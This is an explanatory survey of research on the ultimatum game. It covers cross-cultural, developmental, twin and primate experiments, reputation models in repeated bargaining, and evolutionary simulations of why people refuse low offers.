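In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), Henrich and colleagues replaced the market ranking with the percentage of calories that a household bought rather than grew, hunted or gathered. People offered more in populations that bought more of their food. Followers of a world religion such as Christianity or Islam also tended to offer more, though not in every game. People in larger communities were more willing to punish low offers. The results are better evidence for the link with markets than those of the first round, but they still show only a correlation across 15 populations that differ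 in many other ways.

Henrich and colleagues think people evolved an ability to learn the preferences and norms of the society they are born into. Different societies can then settle on different norms, each of which is stable once most people follow it. The variation between societies fits this theory and counts against the idea that evolution gave everyone the same minimum acceptable offer. But it would also fit a theory in which people evolved to respond to local conditions, such as the risk of making enemies, with little need for cultural learning.

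### Children

If people learn norms of fairness, children should acquire them gradually. William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Steven Liday studied bargaining among children aged 7 to 18 in *Bargaining by Children* (2003). Younger children made and accepted smaller offers than older ones. But even the younger children gave much less as dictators than they offered in the ultimatum game, so they already understood that a responder might refuse. Güth and Kocher call the results of such studies mixed, but conclude that offers generally rise and disagreements become less common during childhood.

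Some of this change is strategic. Nikolaus Steinbeis and colleagues found in 2012 that the gap between children's ultimatum offers and dictator gifts grew with age. Differences in impulse control helped explain the trend, but changes in how much children cared about others did not. A proposer also has to imagine how the responder will feel. In 2010 Haruto Takagishi and colleagues found that preschoolers who understood that other people can hold false beliefs made higher offers than those who did not. Elisabeth Hill and David Sally found that about a third of autistic children and adults offered nothing, which Henrich and colleagues attribute to difficulty imagining the responder's reaction.

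Responders' reasons also change with age. In 2007 Matthias Sutter compared children, teenagers and university students in games where the proposer chose between an unequal split and one alternative. All three groups considered what else the proposer could have offered, but the children and teenagers gave more weight than the students did to the split itself.

Children both learn and mature biologically as they grow up, so an age trend in one country can't show which of the two is responsible. In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (2015), Peter Blake and colleagues therefore compared 866 pairs of children. The experimenter proposed how to divide some sweets between two children, and one of them could accept the division or refuse it, leaving both with nothing. In all seven societies, children came to refuse divisions that gave them less than the other child as they got older. Older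 children also refused divisions that gave them more, but only in the United States, Canada and Uganda.

Refusing to be worse off therefore seems to develop across many societies, while refusing to be better off depends more on the society. This resembles the results from adults, except that the Au and Gnau refused large offers from another player, who might have expected something in return. An experimenter chose the children's divisions, so the children cannot have refused in order to punish a greedy proposer.

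### Twins

Another approach is to ask whether genes help explain why some people in the same society refuse more than others. In *Heritability of ultimatum game responder behavior* (2007), Björn Wallace and colleagues had Swedish twins play for real money. Identical twins have nearly all their genes in common, and fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, genetic differences account for roughly

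2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

of the variation in a trait. Correlations of 0.4 and 0.2, for example, would give an estimate of 40%. Using a more elaborate version of this reasoning, Wallace and colleagues estimated that genetic differences explained more than 40% of the variation in responders' behavior. The twins' shared family environment explained very little.

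This is consistent with the evidence that societies matter, because all the twins came from Sweden and the study could not measure the effect of growing up among the Hadza instead of the Machiguenga. Heritability also does not explain why people refuse low offers. A partly heritable trait need not have helped anyone's ancestors survive, and a trait that evolution has made universal may have no heritability, because nobody differs in it.

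### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Comparing humans with other apes can help show when a trait evolved. In *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game* (2007), Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello adapted Falk and colleagues' games, which limited the proposer to two options. One chimpanzee chose between two trays, each holding raisins for both animals, and pulled the chosen tray halfway. The other could pull it the rest of the way, so that both could eat, or leave it, so that neither could.

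One tray always held eight raisins for the proposer and two for the responder. The other held a split of 5/5, 2/8, 10/0 or another 8/2, with the proposer's share listed first. Proposers usually took the larger share. Responders accepted nearly every offer that gave them any raisins, and the proposer's other option did not significantly affect their decisions. The only offers they often refused were those that gave them nothing, and they accepted many of those too.

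A responder loses nothing by accepting an offer of zero, but some chimpanzees that did so may have pulled the tray without much thought about who would get what. The apparatus may also have been too complicated. In 2012 Ingrid Kaiser, with Jensen, Call and Tomasello, tried a simpler game in which the proposer could first steal food from the responder. Chimpanzees and bonobos still accepted all offers above zero, whether or not the proposer had stolen.

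Darby Proctor and colleagues, by contrast, concluded in *Chimpanzees play the ultimatum game* (2013) that chimpanzees share a human sense of fairness. They tested six chimpanzees and 20 children aged two to seven. The proposer chose between two tokens, one for an equal split and one for a split that favoured the proposer, and the partner had to pass the chosen token to the experimenter before either could get a reward. Both chimpanzees and children chose the equal split more often when they needed the partner's help than when the partner had no say.

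Jensen, Call and Tomasello objected that the responders had never refused an offer, so the experiment gave no evidence that chimpanzees punish unfairness. Proctor and colleagues replied that the proposers' choices still needed explaining, because a proposer who wanted as much food as possible, and whose partner accepted everything, should have kept choosing the unequal split. This is a reasonable point about proposers, although six animals are too few for a firm conclusion about the species. It does not answer the objection about responders, since both teams found that chimpanzees accept unequal offers.

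In other experiments, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys sometimes refused a reward when a partner was getting a better one, as Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal describe in another commentary on the 2005 article by Henrich and colleagues. Because the partner keeps its reward, this is closer to refusing in the impunity game than in the ultimatum game. The refusal could be a protest or just disappointment at not getting the better food.

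If neither chimpanzees nor bonobos give up food to deny it to an unfair partner, the simplest explanation is that our common ancestor did not either, and that the behavior appeared later in the human line. It could have spread through genes, culture or both. But researchers would need to test more species in more varied ways to be confident, because an animal may be capable of behavior it does not show in a particular experiment. Similarly, the Tsimane accepted all 70 offers, but this does not mean they are incapable of refusing.

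## Theory of repeated bargaining between the same two people

When the same two people bargain repeatedly, even a responder who cares only about money may refuse a low offer to get better ones later. Whether this pays depends on how much the later rounds are worth to the responder.

### When a refusal pays for itself

Suppose the same proposer and responder divide a new pie of 10 units in every round, with no fixed last round. Both want only money, and the smallest possible offer is 1 unit. Both value a unit in the next round at *d* units now, where the discount factor *d* is between 0 and 1. It is lower when the players are more impatient or less likely to meet again. If another round is 90% likely and a player values next round's money at 95% of today's, *d* is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Axelrod and Hamilton's condition for cooperation also depends on the chance that the players will meet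 again.

The proposer offers 4 in each round, and the responder refuses anything less. If the responder ever accepts less than 4, the proposer decides that the threat to refuse was empty and offers 1 in every later round, which the responder accepts. The two players need only remember their own past rounds, whereas in the models that De Silva and Sigmund analysed in *Public Good Games with Incentives* (2010), word of a low deal could also reach other people.

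Now suppose the proposer offers some amount *x* below 4. A responder who accepts gets *x* now and 1 in each later round, which is worth *x* + *d*/(1 − *d*). A responder who refuses gets nothing now and 4 in each later round, which is worth 4*d*/(1 − *d*). Refusing is at least as good if

*x* ≤ 3*d*/(1 − *d*).

The responder should therefore refuse an offer of 1 if *d* is at least 1/4, an offer of 2 if *d* is at least 2/5, and an offer of 3 if *d* is at least 1/2. With a *d* of 0.8, refusing 3 units now brings later gains worth 12.

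If *d* is at least 1/2, the proposer does best by offering 4 every round. This earns the proposer 6 each time, while a lower offer earns nothing in that round and doesn't raise the proposer's earnings in later rounds. If *d* is 0.45, the responder will accept 3. The proposer then gets 7 in that round and 9 in every later round, so the threat to refuse doesn't keep offers at 4.

These strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium when *d* is at least 1/2, because the responder would gain by carrying out the threat. However, the result depends on how much a single lapse damages the responder's reputation. If the proposer went back to offering 4 after one round of offering 1, refusing would gain the responder only 3*d*. The responder would then refuse an offer of 1 if *d* was at least 1/3, but would always accept 3. If the low offers lasted two rounds, the responder would refuse 3 if *d* was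 at least about 0.62.

### Why repetition does not select a fair split

The same argument works if the responder refuses anything below *F* instead of anything below 4, and still gets 1 in every later round after giving in. Refusing now gains the responder (*F* − 1)*d*/(1 − *d*) in later rounds. The hardest offer to refuse is *F* − 1, and the responder does at least as well by refusing it as by accepting it if *d* is at least 1/2, whatever *F* is.

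So if *d* is at least 1/2, the responder can hold out for 5, or even for 9. A proposer facing a responder who refuses anything less than 9 will offer 9 and keep 1, because any lower offer earns nothing. In another equilibrium, the proposer offers 1 every time and the responder accepts, because refusing gains the responder nothing if the proposer will offer 1 whatever happens.

This is an example of the folk theorem, a general result about repeated games. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a version for two players who discount the future in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold them. If both players are patient enough, any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than their minimax payoff can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In their proof, players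 who depart from the agreed behavior are punished for a period, and so is anyone who fails to carry out the punishment.

In the 10-unit game, the proposer can limit the responder to 1 unit per round, and the responder can leave the proposer with nothing by refusing every offer. Almost any division is therefore possible between patient players, including wasteful arrangements in which they split the 10 units equally in one round and get nothing in the next.

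Repetition can therefore explain how a fair split lasts between two selfish people, but not why they chose that split instead of 9/1. Fehr and Schmidt made a similar objection to Binmore and Shaked's theory of social norms. A shared norm or the pair's own history might determine the split, but the folk theorem doesn't explain how.

### A known last round

Suppose both players know that they will play exactly 20 rounds. In round 20, refusing cannot improve any later offer, so a responder who wants only money accepts 1 unit, and the proposer offers 1. In round 19, both players know that the next offer will be 1 whatever they do, so refusing is again pointless. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the responder gets 1 unit in each round, as in the one-shot game.

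In 1978 Reinhard Selten made this argument about a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of its markets. The store has no reason to fight the last competitor, so by backward induction it has no reason to fight any of the earlier ones. Selten called this the chain-store paradox, because one might expect the store to start a price war with the first few competitors to frighten off the others.

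The argument requires both players to know the number of rounds, to know that the other knows it, and so on. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from this assumption makes cooperation possible. The argument also requires the proposer to be certain that the responder cares only about money, which one-shot experiments give proposers good reason to doubt.

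### A small doubt about the responder

Kreps and Wilson (1982) showed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that even a slight doubt of this kind can stop the unravelling. Their model is about the chain store, but it also fits an ultimatum game in which the proposer can offer only 1 or 4. Suppose the proposer thinks that with probability *p* the responder is a "refuser", who always turns down 1 out of anger or dislike of unequal splits. Otherwise the responder is ordinary and wants only money. For simplicity, neither player discounts the future.

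In the last round, an ordinary responder accepts 1. Offering 1 therefore earns the proposer 9(1 − *p*) on average, and offering 4 earns 6, so the proposer offers 4 if *p* is above 1/3.

With two rounds left, a smaller doubt is enough. Suppose *p* is 20% and the proposer offers 1. If ordinary responders always accepted, a refusal would prove that the responder was a refuser, and the proposer would offer 4 in the last round. An ordinary responder could then give up 1 unit to gain 3, so would want to refuse. But if ordinary responders always refused, the proposer would learn nothing from a refusal. The last offer would still be 1, so an ordinary responder would lose 1 unit by refusing and gain nothing.

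In equilibrium, ordinary responders refuse half the time. The total chance of refusal is then 20% + (80% × 50%) = 60%, and a refusal raises the proposer's estimate of *p* from 20% to 20/60, or one-third. The proposer is then indifferent between the two offers in the last round, and offers 4 one time in three. An ordinary responder who refuses therefore loses 1 unit and gains 3 with probability one-third, so they are indifferent between accepting and refusing.

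The responder would refuse a low offer in the first of the two rounds 60% of the time, so that offer earns the proposer only 3.6 on average. Over both rounds, starting with a low offer earns an average of 10.8, while offering 4 and then 1 earns 13.2. The proposer therefore starts with the fair offer of 4, even though the responder is probably ordinary.

With *n* rounds left, the proposer offers 4 if *p*, the chance that the responder is a refuser, is greater than (1/3)ⁿ. Each extra round therefore cuts the required chance to a third. A 1% chance is enough when at least five rounds are left, so in a 20-round game the proposer would offer 4 in each of the first 16 rounds. A 0.1% chance is enough when at least seven rounds are left.

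Kreps and Wilson's results imply that, with these payoffs, an ordinary responder still accepts the first low offer if they care too little about the future, meaning that their discount factor is below 1/4. The same cut-off applies to refusing an offer of 1 in the game with no fixed end, because in both games the responder gives up 1 unit by refusing and can gain 3 more in each later round.

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) applied the same idea to cooperation. One player thinks there is a small chance that the other can only play tit for tat. A selfish player then has reason to imitate tit for tat, because defecting would reveal their selfishness and end the cooperation. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit, which depends on the size of that chance but not on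 the length of the game.

The limit can be very high. Suppose each player earns 1 if both cooperate, earns 0 if both defect, earns 1.5 for exploiting a cooperator and loses 1 when exploited. With a 1% doubt, the formula from Kreps and colleagues guarantees cooperation only while more than about 700 rounds remain. The guarantee covers only equilibria that cannot be improved for one player without hurting the other. Kreps and colleagues note that cooperation may last much longer than the formula guarantees. Andreoni and Miller tested the model experimentally in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behavior well.

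Proposers in the ultimatum game have more than a slight doubt that responders will accept a low offer. Slonim and Roth's estimates imply that nearly all responders would refuse 10% of the smallest pie in their experiment, even with a new opponent each round. Proposers therefore have reason to offer more than 1 even in the last round. In the model, even responders who would accept 1 in a one-shot game have a reason to act like refusers until the end is near.

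### Which kind of refuser?

Kreps and Wilson's model selects one of the many outcomes the folk theorem allows, but only because it specifies which kind of refuser the proposer suspects. Suppose the possible offers are 1 and 7, and the proposer thinks the responder may be a type who refuses anything below 7. If *p* is the proposer's probability of this type and *n* is the number of rounds left, the proposer now offers 7 when *p* is greater than (2/3)ⁿ. With at least 12 rounds left, a probability of 1% is enough, and ordinary responders can then get 7 by imitating this greedier type.

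Fudenberg and Maskin proved a general version of this result. They showed that any outcome the folk theorem allows in a game with no fixed end can be supported by changing the kind of unusual player that people suspect, however small the probability that a player is unusual. Kreps and Wilson had already suspected something similar, and pointed out that game theory cannot determine what doubts people have.

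Experimental evidence can narrow the choice. Many people refuse offers of 20%, but very few refuse an equal split because they want more. A selfish responder can therefore pass more easily as someone who insists on 4 than as someone who insists on 7. This explanation assumes that real people have fairness preferences, which selfish players can imitate.

In *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, Schmidt (1992) objected that Fudenberg and Maskin allow only one hand-picked kind of unusual player at a time. He considered a player who could be any of many types. In some games, if one of these types always follows the strategy the player would most like to commit to, the player can earn nearly as much as if they really were committed, whatever other types are possible. This requires that the strategy hold the opponent to their minimax payoff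 and that the player be patient enough compared with the opponent.

In the 10-unit game, this result favours the proposer. A proposer would most like to commit to offering 1, which holds the responder to the minimum of 1 unit. A responder would most like to insist on 9, but this leaves the proposer with 1 unit when the responder could hold the proposer to nothing, so Schmidt's guarantee doesn't apply to the responder. It wouldn't apply to the proposer either if offers of zero were possible, because a responder who is offered nothing has no reason to accept. Schmidt points out that people dividing a fixed pie are not in pure conflict, since they must cooperate to reach a deal.

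A different model by Schmidt favours the responder. In *Commitment through Incomplete Information in a Simple Repeated Bargaining Game* (1993), a buyer bargains repeatedly with a seller without knowing the seller's costs. Course notes on the model, *Lecture 8* (2023), explain that the buyer names a price each period and the seller accepts or refuses, as in the ultimatum game. A seller with low costs can pretend to have the highest possible costs and credibly refuse any price below that level until close to the end.

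This works if the seller's discount factor is above 0.5, even if the buyer is much more patient. The main difference from Schmidt's general result is that the buyer is uncertain only about the seller's costs. The result also assumes that a seller with the highest possible costs accepts any price that covers them. So which side benefits from a reputation depends on what the other side is uncertain about.

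### When neither side gives way

A proposer can also build a reputation for never offering more than 1, to convince a responder who keeps refusing that more refusals won't bring a better offer. This is the opposite of the reputation for generosity that can attract partners.

Kreps and Wilson extended their model to the case where each side thinks the other might be stubborn. Suppose that about 20 rounds remain, the proposer keeps offering 1, and the responder keeps refusing. Refusing once more costs an ordinary responder 1 unit. If the proposer then gives in, the responder gains 3 units in each remaining round, or about 60 in total. Refusing is therefore worthwhile if the proposer has at least a 1-in-60 chance of giving in.

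The proposer loses 6 units by making another low offer instead of offering 4, but gains about 60 units if the responder gives in. Another low offer is therefore worthwhile if the responder has at least a 1-in-10 chance of giving in. In equilibrium, each side gives in during the round with roughly these chances, which make both players indifferent between giving in and holding out. The same happens in the game of chicken, where each side hopes the other will swerve first.

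Each refusal costs the proposer more than the responder, so the responder has an advantage at the start. Suppose each player thinks there is a 1% chance that the other will never give in. In the continuous-time version of the model, the proposer then gives in immediately about 98% of the time. The players would be evenly matched only if the responder thought there was a 46% chance that the proposer would never give in.

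If the proposer doesn't give in at the start and there is a 1% chance that the responder is stubborn, the conflict can continue for up to 90% of the game before every player who is only pretending to be stubborn has given in. Such a conflict is more likely when each player thinks the other is more likely to be stubborn. If each thinks there is a 50% chance of this, the proposer starts with a low offer about 56% of the time.

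Later theorists found similar conflicts in other models. In *A two-sided reputation result with long-run players* (2013), Atakan and Ekmekci studied a class of repeated games in which both players may be committed to the strategy that suits them best. Unless the players' interests coincide, play approaches a war of attrition as the rounds become more frequent. Atakan and Ekmekci built on Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul's 2000 finding that the same happens in bargaining. In Barbieri and Serena's *All-in Fighting*, rational players fight as hard as they can in early battles to intimidate later rivals, but they profit only if nobody else has the same reputation.

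Fixed partners may therefore refuse more offers than strangers do, at least at first, even if both would be better off agreeing on any split. *Learning (not) to yield* (Avrahami, Güth and colleagues, 2013) describes how, early in a repeated ultimatum game, proposers may offer as little as possible and responders may refuse anything unequal, each hoping to benefit in later rounds. Slembeck, in *Reputations and Fairness in Bargaining*, did find more conflict when people kept the same opponent.

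## Evolutionary models in which past deals become known

Refusing a low offer could benefit a responder even when the next proposer is a stranger, if that stranger knows what the responder has accepted before. In *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) built an evolutionary model of this possibility, in which the same two players never need to meet twice. Responders in the model can gain a reputation for refusing low offers. A proposer's reputation for generosity plays no part, because players cannot choose their partners.

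Two players divide a pie of size 1, and each is equally likely to be the proposer or the responder. A player's strategy consists of *p*, the share they offer as proposer, and *q*, the smallest share they accept as responder. Suppose a player with *p* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.3 meets one with *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.1. When the first player proposes, the second accepts 0.4 and the first keeps 0.6. When the second proposes, the first refuses 0.2 and both get nothing. Over the two games, the first player earns 0.6 and the second earns 0.4. Strategies that earn more become more common, either because successful players have more offspring or because other players imitate them.

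### A small game with two offers

Nowak and colleagues began with a version that allows only two offers, a high one *h* and a low one *l*, both less than half the total. A "low" player offers *l* and accepts it. A "lenient" player offers *h* but would accept *l*. A "fair" player offers *h* and refuses *l*. A fourth strategy, offering *l* but refusing it, dies out because it never earns more than the low strategy and earns less against low players.

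The table shows what the player on the left earns from playing once in each role, when *h* is 0.4 and *l* is 0.1.

| | Against low | Against lenient | Against fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 1 − *l* + *h* = 1.3 | *h* = 0.4 |
| Lenient | 1 − *h* + *l* = 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair | 1 − *h* = 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

In a population with only low and fair players, where a share *x* are low, a low player earns *x* + 0.4(1 − *x*) on average and a fair player earns 0.6*x* + (1 − *x*). The low player earns more only if *x* is above 0.6, or 1 − *h* in general. The low strategy therefore takes over only if it starts with more than 60% of the population, while the fair strategy takes over if it starts with more than 40%.

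Lenient players remove this advantage. In a population without low players, everyone offers 0.4 and everyone accepts, so lenient and fair players earn the same, and their shares of the population can drift by chance. If a few low players appear, lenient players earn more than fair ones, because they accept offers of 0.1 while fair players refuse them and get nothing. Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak (2001), in *Reward and Punishment in Minigames*, explain that selection removes these low players as long as enough fair players remain, but each time it leaves slightly more lenient players than before.

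Once more than two-thirds of the population is lenient, a low player earns more than everyone else, so the low strategy spreads until all players use it. Fair players had kept low offers unprofitable by refusing them. Lenient players benefited from those refusals without ever giving up a payoff by refusing an offer themselves.

### What information changes

Now suppose proposers sometimes find out that a responder has accepted low offers, and those who would normally offer *h* then offer less. Nowak and colleagues call the average reduction *a*. If proposers cut their offer from 0.4 to 0.1 whenever they find this out, an *a* of 0.1 means that they find out about one such responder in three. The earnings become:

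| | Against low | Against lenient | Against fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Lenient | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Fair | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1 |

In a mix of low and fair players, a low player now earns *x* + 0.3(1 − *x*) and a fair player earns 0.7*x* + (1 − *x*). The low strategy wins only if its starting share is above 70%, which is ten percentage points higher than the threshold without information. In general, the threshold is 1 − *h* + *a*.

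The effect on lenient players matters more. A fair player now earns 0.1 more than a lenient one against anybody who makes high offers, and 0.1 less against low players. Fair players therefore increase relative to lenient ones as long as low players make up less than half the population, or in general less than *a*/(*a* + *l*). If *a* is only 0.01 and *l* is still 0.1, the threshold is 9%. So even very little information stops the drift that ruined the fair strategy, provided low players are rare enough.

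A population of low players is also stable, so the outcome depends on where the population starts. Nowak and colleagues argue that random shocks favour fairness in the long run. In the example, a population of low players shifts to fairness if a shock makes just over 30% of them fair, while a fair population shifts the other way only if just over 70% become low players. But the shift to fairness could take a very long time in a large population, because chance rarely changes so many players at once.

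With full information, *a* reaches its maximum of 0.3 and the direction of evolution is reversed. Low and lenient players now earn the same against each other, so a low population can drift towards leniency. Once more than a quarter of the population is lenient, fair players can invade and take over.

Sigmund and colleagues point out that refusing a low offer *l* is a form of punishment, in which the responder loses *l* and the proposer loses 1 − *l*. They compared punishment with a game in which people who receive a gift can return part of it to the giver. A reputation for rewarding givers also encourages gifts, but the result is less stable than with punishment.

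### The full simulation

Nowak and colleagues then simulated 100 players whose *p* and *q* could take any values that added up to no more than 1. In each generation, players played an average of 50 games in each role. They left offspring in proportion to their earnings, and each child inherited its parent's *p* and *q* with random changes of up to 0.005.

A fraction *w* of the players learned of each accepted deal, so about ten players did if *w* was 0.1. Proposers offered the smaller of their own *p* and the lowest offer they knew the responder had accepted. One time in ten they tried an offer up to 0.1 below their *p*, which could reveal responders who would take less. Nobody heard about refusals, so responders protected their reputation by having no low deals on their record.

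Without information about past deals, average offers and minimum acceptable offers stayed close to zero. Random changes kept them slightly above zero by producing a few responders who demanded more. As *w* increased, both averages rose towards half, with the minimum slightly below the offer. More games per generation had the same effect, since they gave each responder more chances to suffer from having accepted a low offer.

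The equal split depends on the rule that *p* + *q* cannot exceed 1. Nowak and colleagues justify this rule by assuming that players do not think the proposer's role is worse than the responder's. Someone who offers 0.7 keeps 0.3, so they should not demand more than 0.3 as responder. Nowak and colleagues acknowledge in a note that without the rule, full information leads to strategies close to (1, 1), where proposers give away nearly everything. A proposer who knows exactly what each responder will accept can only meet that demand or get nothing, so the responder in effect sets the split.

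Players whose *q* is higher than their *p* would refuse offers from people like themselves, so a successful population needs *q* to be no higher than *p*. Together with the rule, this means *q* cannot exceed half. Responders' demands rise when past deals are known, but because of the rule they cannot go past an equal split. The model is therefore a good explanation of how refusing low offers could evolve, but a much weaker one of why people settle on half.

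The small game similarly requires *h* to be less than half. If *h* were 0.7, *l* were 0.1 and *a* were 0.25, the low strategy would need a starting share of more than 55% to beat people who insist on 70% of the pie. With enough information, the same mechanism would then favour a very unequal split.

### Learning and chance without reputation

Other models try to explain refusals without any reputation. In Gale and colleagues' 1995 simulations, refusals survived because low offers became rare.

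Alvin Roth and Ido Erev proposed a model of individual learning in the same year. Each player gives every possible action a weight and chooses each action with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the player adds the money they earned to the weight of the action they chose.

Suppose a proposer starts with a weight of 10 each on offering 5 units and offering 1. If a responder accepts 5, the weight on that offer rises to 15, and the chance of making it again rises from 50% to 60%. If the responder refuses an offer of 1, the weight on that offer stays at 10. Suppose the responder also starts with a weight of 10 each on accepting and refusing 1 unit. Accepting adds only 1 to the weight on accepting, so the chance of accepting next time rises from 50% to about 52%.

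Proposers therefore learn to avoid low offers faster than responders learn to accept them. When Roth and Erev started their simulations from people's early choices in experiments, offers stayed far above the textbook solution for a long time. This may explain why practice changes behavior so little in the laboratory, but the model does not explain why people refuse low offers in the first place.

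In *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (2013), Rand, Tarnita and colleagues gave chance a larger role. In their simulations, each of 100 players plays every other player in both roles. One random player then dies and another reproduces. A player's chance of reproducing is proportional to *e*^(βπ), where π is the player's average earnings and β is the strength of selection. If β is 10, a player who earns 1 is about 148 times as likely to reproduce as one who earns 0.5. If β is 0.1, the higher earner is only 5% more likely to reproduce, and unsuccessful strategies often spread by luck. Some of the offspring are mutants, whose offers and minimum acceptable offers are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

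Under strong selection, the average offer and the average minimum acceptable offer were both close to zero, and under very weak selection, both were close to half. In between, many combinations of selection strength and mutation rate produced average offers of 30–50% and average minimums of 20–35%, the ranges that Rand and colleagues took from experiments.

They explain this by comparing two strategies at a time. Suppose one player offers and demands 30%, and another offers and demands 20%. The second player accepts the first player's offer, so the first gets 70% and the second gets 30%. The first player refuses the second player's offer, which costs the first player 20% and the second 80%. In any such pair, the more demanding player earns more, as long as that player offers less than half.

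A player who demands more out-earns more opponents, but by a smaller margin. If an opponent offers and demands the same share *y*, and *y* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a player who offers and demands *x* earns on average 2*x* − 3*x*² more than the opponent. This advantage is largest when *x* is one-third. Rand and colleagues show that offering and demanding a third is the most common strategy under weak selection and rare mutation.

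More frequent mutation raises offers and lowers the minimum that players accept, because players then meet many strategies at once. With 100 players and a mutation rate of 2%, the most common strategy under weak selection is to offer 37.5% of the sum and accept 25% or more.

Rand and colleagues also asked 140 people online to play for 40 cents and answer questions about their lives. People who found it harder to tell who was successful made higher offers and demanded more, as one would expect if they had learned under weaker selection. People who considered first impressions less reliable made higher offers but did not demand significantly more. Both results fit the model, but two survey answers measure selection and mutation very indirectly, and people who gave different answers may differ in many other ways.

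### Biased mutations

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, argue that the way mutants arise is mainly responsible for the results of both Gale and colleagues and Rand and colleagues. Gale and colleagues' equation for proposers is

change in *x*ᵢ = (1 − δ)(πᵢ − π̄)*x*ᵢ + δ(1/*n* − *x*ᵢ),

where *x*ᵢ is the share of proposers who make offer *i*, πᵢ is what they earn, π̄ is the average proposer's earnings, *n* is the number of possible offers and δ is the mutation rate. The first term increases the share of offers that earn more than average. The second pulls every offer towards the same share, 1/*n*.

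Mutants are therefore equally likely to make any offer, so their average offer is about half the pie. If everyone else offers 10%, mutation raises the average offer whether or not offering more is beneficial. The same is true of responders' demands.

Akdeniz and van Veelen changed both models so that mutants differed only slightly from their parents. In their version of Rand and colleagues' model, a new value was at most ten percentage points above or below the old one, so upward and downward changes were equally likely except near 0 and 100 percent. This substantially lowered average offers and minimum acceptable offers. In Gale and colleagues' model, it took much higher mutation rates to produce the same averages as before.

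Some of the original effect remained, because proposers lose more from a mistake than responders do. A responder who refuses 1 unit out of 10 loses 1 unit, but a proposer who offers 1 to a responder who demands at least 2 loses the 8 units he would have kept by offering 2. Proposers therefore do well to offer a little more than most responders demand.

Akdeniz and van Veelen also found that Gale and colleagues' model can have several stable outcomes at low mutation rates. With 50 possible offers and a mutation rate of 5%, the most common offer could range from about 15% to 19% of the pie, depending on how the population started.

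Weakening selection still brings both averages in Rand and colleagues' model close to half, but Akdeniz and van Veelen show that this creates other problems. In one simulation with very weak selection and rare mutation, nearly everyone had the same strategy at any given time, but that strategy changed over time across the whole range from 0 to 1. Real populations are much more similar to each other and have much more variation within them. The average offer was also below the average minimum acceptable offer nearly half the time, so proposers would often have made offers that most responders refused.

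Rand and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They reported qualitatively similar results with small mutations, and argued that if weak selection only added noise to a preference for zero, zero would still be the most common demand. In their simulations, the most common strategy demanded more than zero. Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that lower demands are always more common in such models, because refusing can only lower a responder's payoff.

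This last argument is incomplete, because refusing can also hurt a competing strategy, as in Rand and colleagues' two-player example. That effect may matter in a small population with few strategies. Even so, matching the average offers in experiments still requires very weak selection if mutations are unbiased.

### Could selfish people just be making mistakes?

Perhaps responders want only money but sometimes choose badly. Economists can model this with a quantal response equilibrium, a concept that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Players in such an equilibrium make mistakes, but they make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. If a selfish responder decides separately about each offer *x*, the chance of acceptance in the standard version is

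*e*^(λ*x*)/(1 + *e*^(λ*x*)),

where a higher λ means fewer mistakes. With a λ of 8, the responder accepts an offer of 10% about 69% of the time and an offer of 30% about 92% of the time. An offer of zero gives the responder no reason to choose either way, so the chance is 50%. Selfish responders should therefore accept every positive offer more often than they refuse it, however many mistakes they make.

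Akdeniz and van Veelen tested this with 1,496 decisions on actual offers, excluding those at the experiments' highest stakes. In their fitted curve, the chance of accepting an offer of zero is about 26%, and it reaches 50% at an offer of about 14% of the pie. More than a third of the decisions come from Slonim and Roth's repeated rounds, so they are not all independent. But the difference from the prediction is large, and separate data collected with the strategy method support the same conclusion.

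A second version assumes that responders choose a minimum acceptable offer in advance. A higher minimum can only lose a selfish responder money, so zero should be the most common choice, and minimums should become steadily less common as they rise. But when Akdeniz and van Veelen combined 2,545 responses from eight strategy-method experiments, they found that more responders had a minimum above 25% and up to 50% than had one below 25%, and that zero was far from the most common choice.

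Rand and colleagues had earlier complained that few experiments reported the whole distribution, and that those that did disagreed. One experiment had peaks at both zero and half. The pooled data are better evidence, although the strategy method tends to make responders demand more. One could still save the explanation by assuming that people who make mistakes usually demand about half, but then that assumption would provide the whole explanation.

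Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that a successful evolutionary model must include some benefit from being someone who refuses low offers. This follows if the behavior evolved for games like this one and people willing to accept lower offers would otherwise always do better, but not if people acquired the habit of refusing in other situations and brought it into the laboratory.

### The benefit of being known to refuse

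The economist Robert Frank described how anger can benefit a bargainer in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*. An angry person may refuse a bad deal even when accepting it would pay more. If others can recognise this temperament, they will make that person better offers.

Akdeniz and van Veelen classify Nowak and colleagues' model as one of this kind of commitment. Besides looking at past deals, proposers could judge what a responder will accept from the responder's face or manner. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite an experiment in which people used such cues to predict refusals with some success.

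Suppose proposers normally offer 30%, but one in five knows the responder's minimum acceptable offer and offers exactly that. A responder with a minimum of 10% gets 10% from one proposer in five and 30% from the others, for an average of 26%. A responder with a minimum of 30% gets 30% every time. A responder with a minimum of 60% gets it from one proposer in five and nothing from the rest, for an average of 12%. So even when few proposers know a responder's minimum, a responder earns the most by demanding the usual offer. Demanding 60% would earn more only if more than half of proposers knew.

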